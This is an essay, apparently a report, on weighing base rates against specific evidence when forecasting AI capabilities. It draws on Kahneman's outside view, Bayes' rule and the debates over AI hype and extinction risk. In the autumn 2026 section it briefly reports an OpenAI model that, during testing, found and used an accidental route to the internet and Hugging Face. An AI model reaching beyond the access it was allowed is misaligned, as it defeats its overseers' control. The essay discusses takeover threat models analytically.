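# Base Rates and Specific Evidence in Forecasting AI Capabilities

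## Two ways to make a forecast

People who forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do can draw on two kinds of information. One is the history of comparable cases, such as earlier inventions, research programmes and predictions about machines. The other is specific evidence, meaning observations of the AI systems themselves, such as test results, controlled trials and pieces of their work that people have checked.

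Base rates and specific evidence often support opposite forecasts. Many people presume that claims of revolutionary technological change are false or exaggerated, a rule of thumb called the hype heuristic. The rule rests on the belief that most such claims have failed in the past. Deciding how much to rely on it when forecasting AI, and when evidence about the systems should override it, is a new case of an old problem in the psychology of judgement.

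On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof came as about 17 million lines of code for a proof-checking program. People forecasting what next year's systems will do now have to weigh results this big against a skepticism that has often served people well.

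### The curriculum team

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school course in judgement and decision making. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a meeting about a year into the work. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

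He then asked a member who was an expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch, and to say how long they had taken to finish from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that all the others he could recall had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman asked whether the present team was better than those teams. The expert said it was slightly below average in resources and potential.

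The team dropped the subject, carried on, and finished the project about eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody ever used the textbook, Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, a later retelling. He adds that the expert's own written estimate had been well within the group's optimistic range, even though the expert knew the history of the other teams, because he had not connected it with his own team.

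The teams that the expert recalled form a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases. A *base rate* is how often something happens in a reference class, before anyone considers the details of the present case; here, 40% of teams gave up. An *outside view* is a forecast based on the outcomes of a reference class, and an *inside view* is a forecast based on the details and causes of the case at hand. The team took an inside view when it reasoned from its syllabus, the number of chapters still to write and the time the first two had taken.

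Kahneman calls the close match between the expert's figures and the outcome a fluke, and he is right not to rely on it, since it was one project and the comparison figures came from one man's memory. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives a better reason for consulting past cases. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. A planner who goes through the steps sees ten things that will probably go right, whereas the completion times of past buildings already include the effects of mishaps, even kinds that nobody would have thought to list.

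### What students expect of themselves

Psychologists call the resulting error the planning fallacy. People trust that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured this error in 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would submit, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

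On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their best estimate, and only 48.7% finished by their worst-case date. The averages somewhat understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. Still, students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The inside view was a good guide to which students would be slow, but it underestimated how long students would take overall.

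In another experiment, the same researchers tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and asked them to predict when they would finish it. A control group only made the prediction. A second group first recalled when they had usually finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish the new assignment if they followed their usual habits, and wrote a plausible story in which they finished on that date.

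| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error (days) | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Remembering past assignments did almost nothing by itself. When students applied those memories to the current assignment, their optimism disappeared, but their forecasts were no more accurate. The typical error stayed near two days, with errors now in both directions. Students would also have done badly if they had simply copied their own base rate, because they remembered finishing such work about one day before the deadline but finished this assignment roughly three to five days before it. Buehler and colleagues also found that observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience and erred towards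 pessimism.

*Backward planning*, a more recent study of the same bias, notes that later researchers have found the underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. The case for using the outside view as a corrective is therefore solid for such tasks, but they are a narrow kind of forecasting problem. The new case was another student assignment, much like the earlier ones, and nobody had to argue about what to compare it with.

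### Mixing the two

Kahneman and Tversky never proposed that forecasters throw the details away. Their 1977 procedure runs in five steps, which they illustrate with a publisher guessing the sales of a book. The publisher picks a reference class, say books on the same topic, and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. Next comes an intuitive estimate for this particular manuscript: 12,000. Then the publisher judges how well such impressions predict sales at all. Someone who could correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time gets a score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1. The last step moves the estimate from the class average towards the impression by that fraction:

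4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher with no skill at picking winners should forecast 4,000 for every book, and one with perfect skill should forecast whatever the impression suggests. Kahneman and Tversky offered this procedure as a suggestion that no one had yet evaluated systematically. They acknowledged that forecasts pulled towards the average will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, but replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, which is not worth it in most situations. That seems right for a publisher with many books, but less satisfactory for AI, where the dispute is about the exceptional outcome itself.

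They also thought some questions have hardly any usable reference class, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. For these, they saw no choice but to rely on what one knows about the case itself. Whether AI belongs with those questions or with the publisher's books depends on which past cases resemble it, and people disagree sharply about that.

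### A term that has spread

By 2021, people were using the phrase "outside view" more broadly than textbooks and theses had. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, listed the things he had heard people call by that name. They included using reference classes, but also extending a trend line, averaging several methods by feel, nudging an estimate to offset a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, calling an event improbable on a hunch, and being put off by an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

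Kokotajlo complained that the term "outside view" was vague, but he objected more to people using its good reputation, which came from experiments, to justify habits those experiments never tested. The Waterloo studies give some support to a student who looks up how long past essays took, but not to a person who dismisses a claim about AI because it sounds odd. Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using both "outside view" and "inside view" and say which method they are using.

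One reviewer of the post had found the distinction useful for years and thought a permanent ban was far too strong. The reviewer argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to retire those words, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Another reviewer continued to use "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that the milder advice was sensible, but he stood by his stronger version.

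His diagnosis is more persuasive than his ban, because the term is useful when defined narrowly. In this report, "outside view" means a forecast made from the outcomes of a reference class, not common sense or other people's opinions. Forecasting by continuing a measured curve into the future is called "trend extrapolation" instead. Under these definitions, someone using the hype heuristic is taking an outside view only if they can name the class of past claims and give at least a rough count of how many failed; without the count, they are reacting to how a claim sounds.

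### Base rates and evidence in one formula

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 4 are the same as a probability of one in five. The rule is then a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

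The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4, or 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, or about 43%. The probability of sickness has more than doubled, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy. If the illness were rare, with prior odds of 1 to 99, the same result would raise the probability only to about 3%.

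The rule also explains what went wrong in Kahneman's meeting. On the expert's figures, the prior odds that such a team would finish at all were 60 to 40. The team was encouraged by its year of progress, but the expert had deliberately recalled teams at the same stage, so those that later gave up had made similar progress. That progress was about as probable for a team that would fail as for one that would succeed. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, which left the odds at about 60 to 40.

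In this scheme a base rate supplies the prior and specific evidence supplies the ratio, so the two are compatible in principle. But a prior can also come from elsewhere. Kahneman and Tversky warned against equating base-rate data with a Bayesian prior, which is whatever a person believed before the latest evidence arrived. The formula does not determine that prior. According to the University of Dundee's textbook page *Bayes' rule*, the rule removes subjectivity from the updating but not from the probabilities that people put into it.

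Two people can still disagree because they start from different priors or because they judge the strength of the evidence differently. If both accept that an AI test result is 20 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, someone who started at odds of 1 to 99 ends at about 17%, while someone who started at 1 to 9 ends at about 69%. People who share a prior of 1 to 9 can also end up far apart, since a likelihood ratio of 2 leads to 18% and a ratio of 50 leads to 85%. Someone who distrusts claims about AI may therefore have a low prior or may think the tests are poor, and each calls for a different reply.

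### Three kinds of claim

This arithmetic helps only if the claim is clear, and people arguing about hype tend to confuse three kinds of claim. A *capability claim* is about what an AI system can do, such as prove a theorem or finish a day's programming. The second kind is about how widely people and firms will use the system, and the third is about what harm may come of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, build much of their case on separating the invention of new AI methods, which raises capability, from product development and from people's decisions to adopt the products. They argue that each moves at its own speed. They expect capabilities to go well beyond today's but the economic transformation to take decades. They discuss risks, including accidents, arms races and misuse, in a separate part of the essay. Narayanan,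 in a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. A person can therefore accept every mathematical result of 2026 and still reject a forecast of rapid economic growth without contradiction.

Reactions to the Riemann proof show how easily people mix claims about AI capability with claims about its use or the purpose of mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and asked in his subtitle why it was not immediately rescuing the market. Share prices depend on expected profits, and therefore on use, so they are weak evidence about whether a system can do mathematics. Marcus also made a claim about capability, judging that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's extensive guidance. De Toffoli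 and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people insight and understanding, which is a claim about what mathematics is for.

Forecasts about capability and forecasts about use also need separate base rates. If a machine worked as promised but found no buyers, it counts as a failure only for forecasts about use. Counting it against capability forecasts would overstate how often they fail.

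## The case for distrusting claims of revolutionary technology

People defend the hype heuristic with at least four arguments. They point to earlier promises that failed, the motives of those who make such promises, the low odds of living at a turning point in history, and how easily a clever argument can mislead. These arguments vary in strength, and most of them bear more on AI's effects than on its capabilities.

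### Promises that came late or never

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that expecting tomorrow to be more or less like today is "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA. He recalls that brilliant people were sure the project would change human life, futurists thought it might end death, and students heard they should plan their careers around it. He calls the consequences "notoriously underwhelming". He also cites the much older record of people who expected the world to end, or to begin afresh, in their own lifetimes. AI enthusiasts reply that this time the prediction is right, but deBoer points out that the earlier believers all thought so too.

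Other common examples of such failures are flying cars, a 3D printer in every home, and the metaverse, the shared virtual world after which Facebook renamed itself in 2021. In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many others working on speech technology believed natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. Between 1997 and 2005, Bill Gates forecast at different times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Companies raised money and launched products with the same expectation. Meeting those expectations took nearly thirty more years and "a completely different technology".

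Pieraccini admits with some embarrassment that he made some of the promises himself. Like Kahneman's curriculum team, the speech researchers knew their project intimately, but the dates they predicted were always too early.

In most of the stock examples, though, the technology worked but had less practical effect than people expected. The Human Genome Project did produce the genome, but medicine changed less than people had hoped. When readers of deBoer's newsletter argued over similar cases, one said that people have long known how to build flying cars, which are illegal in practice. Another guessed that perhaps 10% of what enthusiasts promised for 3D printing had come about. But the discussion also showed that the printers can do much of what people expected, though not cheaply enough to displace ordinary manufacturing.

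Speech recognition is different because for decades the machines could not do what their makers had promised, though eventually they could. Someone who applied the hype heuristic in 1997 would have been right to doubt the early dates but wrong to conclude that the technology would never work.

Pieraccini criticizes particular claims about today's systems rather than dismissing them all because of his old disappointment. He calls large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing. But he tests vendors' promise that a team of cooperating AI agents will outperform a single model. He built a travel planner both ways and found that, with equal computing power, the single model did as well as the teams. The test covered only one task, but a buyer can learn more about agents from it than from the history of speech recognition.

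### Who gains from being believed

A company that announces a breakthrough usually attracts customers and investors if people believe it. Some critics apply this point to alarming announcements too. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of human extinction are really declaring their own work "maximally important" and in need of unprecedented investment. deBoer makes a milder complaint about the press, writing that the hosts of a *New York Times* technology podcast regularly interview executives and academics who have a financial stake in how valuable AI appears to be.

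Bayes' rule can quantify this suspicion. Suppose a firm would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time if it had one, and 60% of the time if it had only an ordinary improvement that it could pass off as one. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a listener who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to about 14%. The more willing a firm is to present ordinary improvements as breakthroughs, the closer the ratio gets to 1 and the less a listener learns from the announcement.

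A motive to exaggerate is therefore a reason to ignore a claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Critics sometimes conclude that a danger is imaginary when they have shown only that warning about it is good for business.

The discount also applies only to the extent that a claim rests on the speaker's word. Anthropic had strong reasons to want people to believe the Riemann proof, but the program that checked it accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it. Many claims about AI rest partly on the speaker's word. A company's own test scores, for example, are harder to invent than a slogan, but the company chooses which scores to publish.

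### One century in three thousand

deBoer has also offered an argument from arithmetic, which he calls the temporal Copernican principle, after the astronomer who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, quotes it at length. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000. A person who lives to 100 sees only a sliver of that span, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the sliver contained the most important period of all. deBoer put the share at 0.33%. In fact 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, or one part in 3,000, so his slip made his own case look ten times weaker than it was.

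Scott Alexander, the blogger who corrected the figure, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the world. He replies that deBoer's calculation assumes that great events are scattered evenly over time, which is true of asteroid strikes but not of events that people cause. Alexander thinks that humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a warning of incoming American missiles was real. If such events were spread evenly over 300,000 years, it would be an enormous coincidence that deBoer was alive for this one. But people were clearly more likely to invent apocalyptic weapons in the twentieth century than in any given century of the Stone Age.

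Alexander then tries other ways of spreading events out, using deBoer's life so far as the sample lifetime.

| If great events are spread evenly over | Share falling within the lifetime |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033% |
| People who have ever lived | about 7% |
| Growth in world output, in dollars | about 66% |
| Growth in world output, in proportional terms | about 20% |
| Growth in productivity, in proportional terms | about 15% |

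He prefers the proportional measures for technology. An invention that raises a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than a tractor that raises it from 10,000 to 10,100, although the tractor adds more bushels. He estimates a 15% chance that the most important advance so far falls within deBoer's lifetime. He doubles this to about 30% for an upheaval on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which has happened twice. He suggests perhaps 7% for the end of the world, with much less confidence.

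These numbers are rough. The 20% in the table depends on when the count begins, and it implies a starting world economy of about half a trillion dollars. Starting instead from five million foragers, each producing $1,000 worth of goods a year, would cut the share to about 11%. Two revolutions are also a very small reference class. Still, 11% is more than 300 times deBoer's figure, and the starting probability greatly affects how strong the evidence must be. To reach even odds, someone who starts from one chance in 3,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3,000, while someone who starts from 30% needs a ratio of only 2.3.

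Alexander also accepts that specific evidence can override his prior. He notes that a newborn has about a 0.05% chance of being in Los Angeles, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that estimate at once.

Only the psychological part of deBoer's argument holds up. If people in every age have felt that they were living at the great turning point, then the feeling is about as common among those who are wrong as among those who are right, so it should count for almost nothing as evidence. This does not weaken other kinds of evidence, such as test results.

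### Judging an argument by its believers

In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk, Maciej Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that strangers in robes come to the front door and say a UFO will visit Earth in two years and humanity must prepare. After an hour of questions, their case seems airtight. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and anyone with some experience of life can recognise a cult. In Cegłowski's terms, taking the inside view means weighing the strangers' case on its merits, and taking the outside view means judging by how they look and live.

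Cegłowski was arguing against the claim in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that a machine as intelligent as a person could redesign itself repeatedly until nobody could control it. He objected on the merits, noting, for example, that AI was progressing by pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which left no obvious part for a machine to keep tuning. But he wanted listeners to hesitate even if his objections failed, because belief in superintelligence looked to him like a religion. Its believers, he said, hope for immortality, multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers, need money urgently and admire one another for outlandish ideas.

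Cegłowski took his reason for resisting persuasion from Alexander. As a young man, Alexander read eccentric rewritings of history, and each one convinced him until he read the rebuttal, which convinced him too. The rewritings contradicted one another, so they could not all be true, and he concluded that he should not trust his own sense of being convinced. This is the soundest part of Cegłowski's case. Someone who finds false arguments as persuasive as true ones learns nothing from being persuaded, and is right to keep their existing opinion.

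The robes in Cegłowski's example are weaker evidence. His "outside view" does not start from the outcomes of past cases, so it is one of the looser uses of the term that Kokotajlo complained about. To turn it into a forecast, someone would have to find earlier groups with the same traits and count how often they were right. The traits also hardly matter once a claim can be tested. Cegłowski compared worrying about AI to string theory, a branch of physics that nobody could test with existing equipment. That was a fair description of arguments about superintelligence in 2016, but experiments can test claims about what current systems can do.

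Cegłowski opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea must have sounded at least as strange as a UFO, but they ignored how it sounded, worked through the nuclear reactions and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood the relevant laws fairly well. He thinks nobody understands minds nearly as well, which is a reason for doubt about AI that has nothing to do with cults.

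### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case against expecting a sudden transformation, and it does not depend on suspicion of anyone's motives or character. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They describe what they see as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

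*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, emphasises the obstacles between a gain in capability and its effects, such as the time organisations and laws take to adjust. A more capable model does not remove these obstacles. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of failing to modernise it are obvious.

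Interest in the original essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. The guide points out what many of their admirers had missed, that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. In other words, they think news about capabilities has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for whether AI's effects will be slow. Their position is therefore also little help in forecasting what AI will be able to do.

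They do predict, and the guide repeats, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reason that skilled forecasters with simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, so extra computation would not help as decisively as it does in chess. Contests between people and machines can test this prediction, which makes it more useful here than the forecast of "decades".

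The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) challenges the theory's starting point in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. The blogger thinks it was once reasonable to presume that AI could not do a given task until enthusiasts proved otherwise, but that the burden of proof is now on the doubters, because a company can pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and then train a model on the recordings. If that is right, AI could also take over much of the slow work of adoption, such as building products and managing other AI systems. But it could not pass laws or force institutions to change, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on these legal and institutional obstacles.

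Narayanan has since qualified this view. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. But in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, he called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improving AI as an example (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He also said "We're not AI skeptics," though he still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

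Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class is general-purpose technologies, which they say were adopted slowly, over decades. Ordinary use of generative AI seems to fit this pattern so far. Vinsel (2026) writes in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking it up "in the most normal way imaginable". This evidence supports a forecast about use, but someone who cites it to doubt that AI will soon do a particular task is using a base rate from the wrong class.

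### A bet on an ordinary economy

deBoer's doubts are also mainly about effects, and he has offered Alexander a wager on them. One condition is that no single occupational category tracked by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) will have lost half or more of its jobs by 14 February 2029. One reader summed up most of the other conditions as saying that the American economy will be recognisably the same in three years. With more than two years still to run, the question is open.

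Readers of deBoer's offer thought the jobs condition was the one most likely to lose him the bet. The bureau's categories can be very narrow, and one reader suggested counting only those with at least a million jobs. Another asked how often in the past any category had lost half its jobs in three years. That is the base rate for the bet, and without it we couldn't learn much about AI from who won. If small occupations often collapse for reasons unrelated to AI, deBoer could lose even if AI had done nothing remarkable.

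The jobs condition does not test what AI can do. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer also claimed that large language models do not reason and that their feats are mostly "tricks". He based this on how the models work, which he described as imitating the statistics of text. That is an inside view, although he usually recommends the outside view. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this claim, but he could still win every condition about the economy.

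### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, a figure Tom's Hardware used in its headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

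Sinha (2026) says in the commentary *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety fears have taken over public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Sinha attributes the latest round of fears to Coxon's resignation and to an OpenAI model gaining access to the data platform Hugging Face during testing.

The science writer Philip Ball answered within days in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but argued that most predictions from inside the industry have been wrong and that working there makes people less reliable. He wrote that Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air", and added that alarm can become a kind of salesmanship and distract from fraud and deepfakes. In October he changed his argument. In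 *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he contends that the proper reply to the industry has little to do with probabilities, because the industry has set the terms of the debate.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) allows that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, since he spent about three years at the two companies, but considers some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise. This is a more careful rule about insiders' authority than Ball's, and a better one, because listeners can use it to decide which parts of the testimony to believe.

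In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues by induction from a century of failed prophecies, including a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war. But Mueller also endorses the view that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If past dangers receded partly because people took warnings seriously, the failed prophecies are poor evidence that the warnings were unnecessary.

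Mueller also jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists will claim to have been 90% right. Another decade of survival would indeed be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. The probability of survival is 90% if the risk is 10% and 100% if there is no risk, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9.

Lists like Mueller's need checking case by case. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places AI in a series of panics that it says all proved wrong. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 warning that another pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, which it contrasts with the 7 million killed by Covid-19 in three years. The predicted toll may have been too high, but a pandemic began within months of the warning, and the 7 million includes only the deaths that countries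 reported.

Michael Lind's reply, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), is mainly about regulation. Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with any threats from AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine and national security, so he thinks it is a mistake to regulate it as one thing. The wider dispute was still running in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguished AI safety from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

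Mueller and Lind were answering a claim about harm, and Ball mostly was too. He came closest to answering a claim about capability in two places. First, he doubted a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. That forecast depends on both what AI can discover and how fast medicine can use it. Second, he cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. That is a strong reply to the claim that the model was beyond human control. But the model still found and used the route, and OpenAI's carelessness does not diminish that ability.

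## The land-mine analogy and the objection that most things are harmless

Critics such as Mueller and deBoer judge new claims about AI by how earlier claims about other things turned out. This method can miss evidence specific to the new claim. By analogy, almost everything people step on is harmless, but a walker who sees a metal disc with a pressure plate and wires should judge it by those features rather than by the harmlessness of most other objects.

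Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 objects on a stretch of ground is a mine, and that a pressure plate and wires are visible on half of the mines but on only 1 in 100,000 harmless objects. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00001 = 50,000, which raises the odds that the disc is a mine from 1 to 9,999 to about 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Counting gives the same result, since a million objects would include 50 mines with a visible plate and wires and about 10 harmless objects that look the same. Assuming that every object is harmless would be correct for 9,999 objects in 10,000 but incorrect for most of those with a visible plate and wires.

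Now suppose the walker cannot see the object, but a man who sells metal detectors shouts a warning. Because nervous walkers buy detectors, he shouts at 30% of harmless objects as well as 90% of mines. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a shout raises the probability of a mine from 0.01% to about 0.03%. Among the same million objects, he would shout about 300,000 times, and 90 of those shouts would be at mines.

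People who say that AI is all hype and people who are alarmed by it can accept the same base rate. Those who call it hype are often thinking of a salesman's exaggerated claims, while those who are alarmed think they have seen specific evidence of danger, like the wires of a land mine.

### The salesman and the other witnesses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine much smarter than people would wipe out humanity. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they give the familiar reply that a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and conclude that people have to examine the technology instead of the press releases.

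The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, has a sharper version. The reviewer writes that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, few people would dwell on the thought that the company was probably overselling it. But the example works only because everyone knows nuclear weapons are possible. If Microsoft announced a perpetual motion machine, people would be right to respond that the company was overselling it.

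Yudkowsky and Soares only partly follow their own advice to ignore "the people standing nearby". They point to worried people who have nothing to sell, including a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of nervous researchers, and mention that they themselves were giving warnings years before today's AI companies existed. Such witnesses deserve more attention than the salesman. Suppose one of them shouts a warning at 90% of mines and 3% of harmless things. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and the warning raises the probability of a mine to 0.3%. Three such witnesses who had each looked for themselves would raise it to about 73%, but if two of them were only repeating the third, it would stay near 0.3%.

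The number of worried researchers therefore matters less than how independently they came to worry. The Argument's reviewer observes that many people now working on AI safety are Yudkowsky's converts. Their warnings partly repeat his, though a convert who goes on to study the systems can add something new.

The supplement also argues that the companies play the danger down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he spoke to Congress about privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other concerns, but not extinction. This is evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is just advertising. But Altman may only be suiting his warnings to his audience, in which case listeners learn little from them either way.

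### Has anyone recognised a mine?

The main objection to the analogy is that it starts from an object everybody can recognise as a mine, and so assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether today's AI systems have anything like a pressure plate. People know what a pressure plate is for because they have dug up mines and taken them apart, but nobody has had a superintelligence to examine.

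The computer scientist Cal Newport makes this complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* about a conversation in which Yudkowsky explained why superintelligent machines would be bad news but not how anyone would build them. Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why the speaker was so sure dinosaurs were coming back, and would expect a realistic and specific answer.

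Others found similar gaps in the book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that a reader would expect the book to be full of evidence for its title, but it isn't. They are defending their own work in AI against people who say it will destroy the world, so they have a motive too. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The Argument's reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals of its own could probably kill everyone, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue that companies couldn't build one without such goals. The reviewer suggests that most people who disagree with them expect a much better version of ChatGPT.

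This dispute is about how often harmless objects have a plate and wires, which was assumed to be 1 in 100,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio would fall from 50,000 to 500 and the probability of a mine from 83% to about 5%. Uncertainty about the rate lowers the probability nearly as much. A walker who thinks the two rates equally likely has to average them, which gives about 1 in 2,000 and a 9% probability of a mine. A person can be confident that an alarming object is a mine only if they are confident that harmless objects hardly ever look like it.

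That is a good objection to using the analogy as proof that AI is dangerous. But it doesn't support dismissing the danger on the base rate alone, because a critic who asks what the wires are connected to is already examining the object. Newport's demand for a mechanism and Lawfare's list of questions are both requests for specific evidence. A danger can also be probable without being proven, and the walker would have proof only when the mine exploded.

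How the conference should treat Newport's speaker depends on how far the cloning has progressed. The Argument quotes Altman, who wrote in June 2025 that people were about to find out how far beyond human intelligence they could go, and Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote a month later that superintelligence was "now in sight". On their own, these statements are more sales talk. They would deserve more attention if the same companies had already achieved the equivalent of cloning some smaller extinct reptiles. The reviewer thinks that AI systems are improving on every available measure, but still bets that the current projects will produce systems that are superhuman in some respects and fall far short of a general superintelligence.

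### Alarming things that proved harmless

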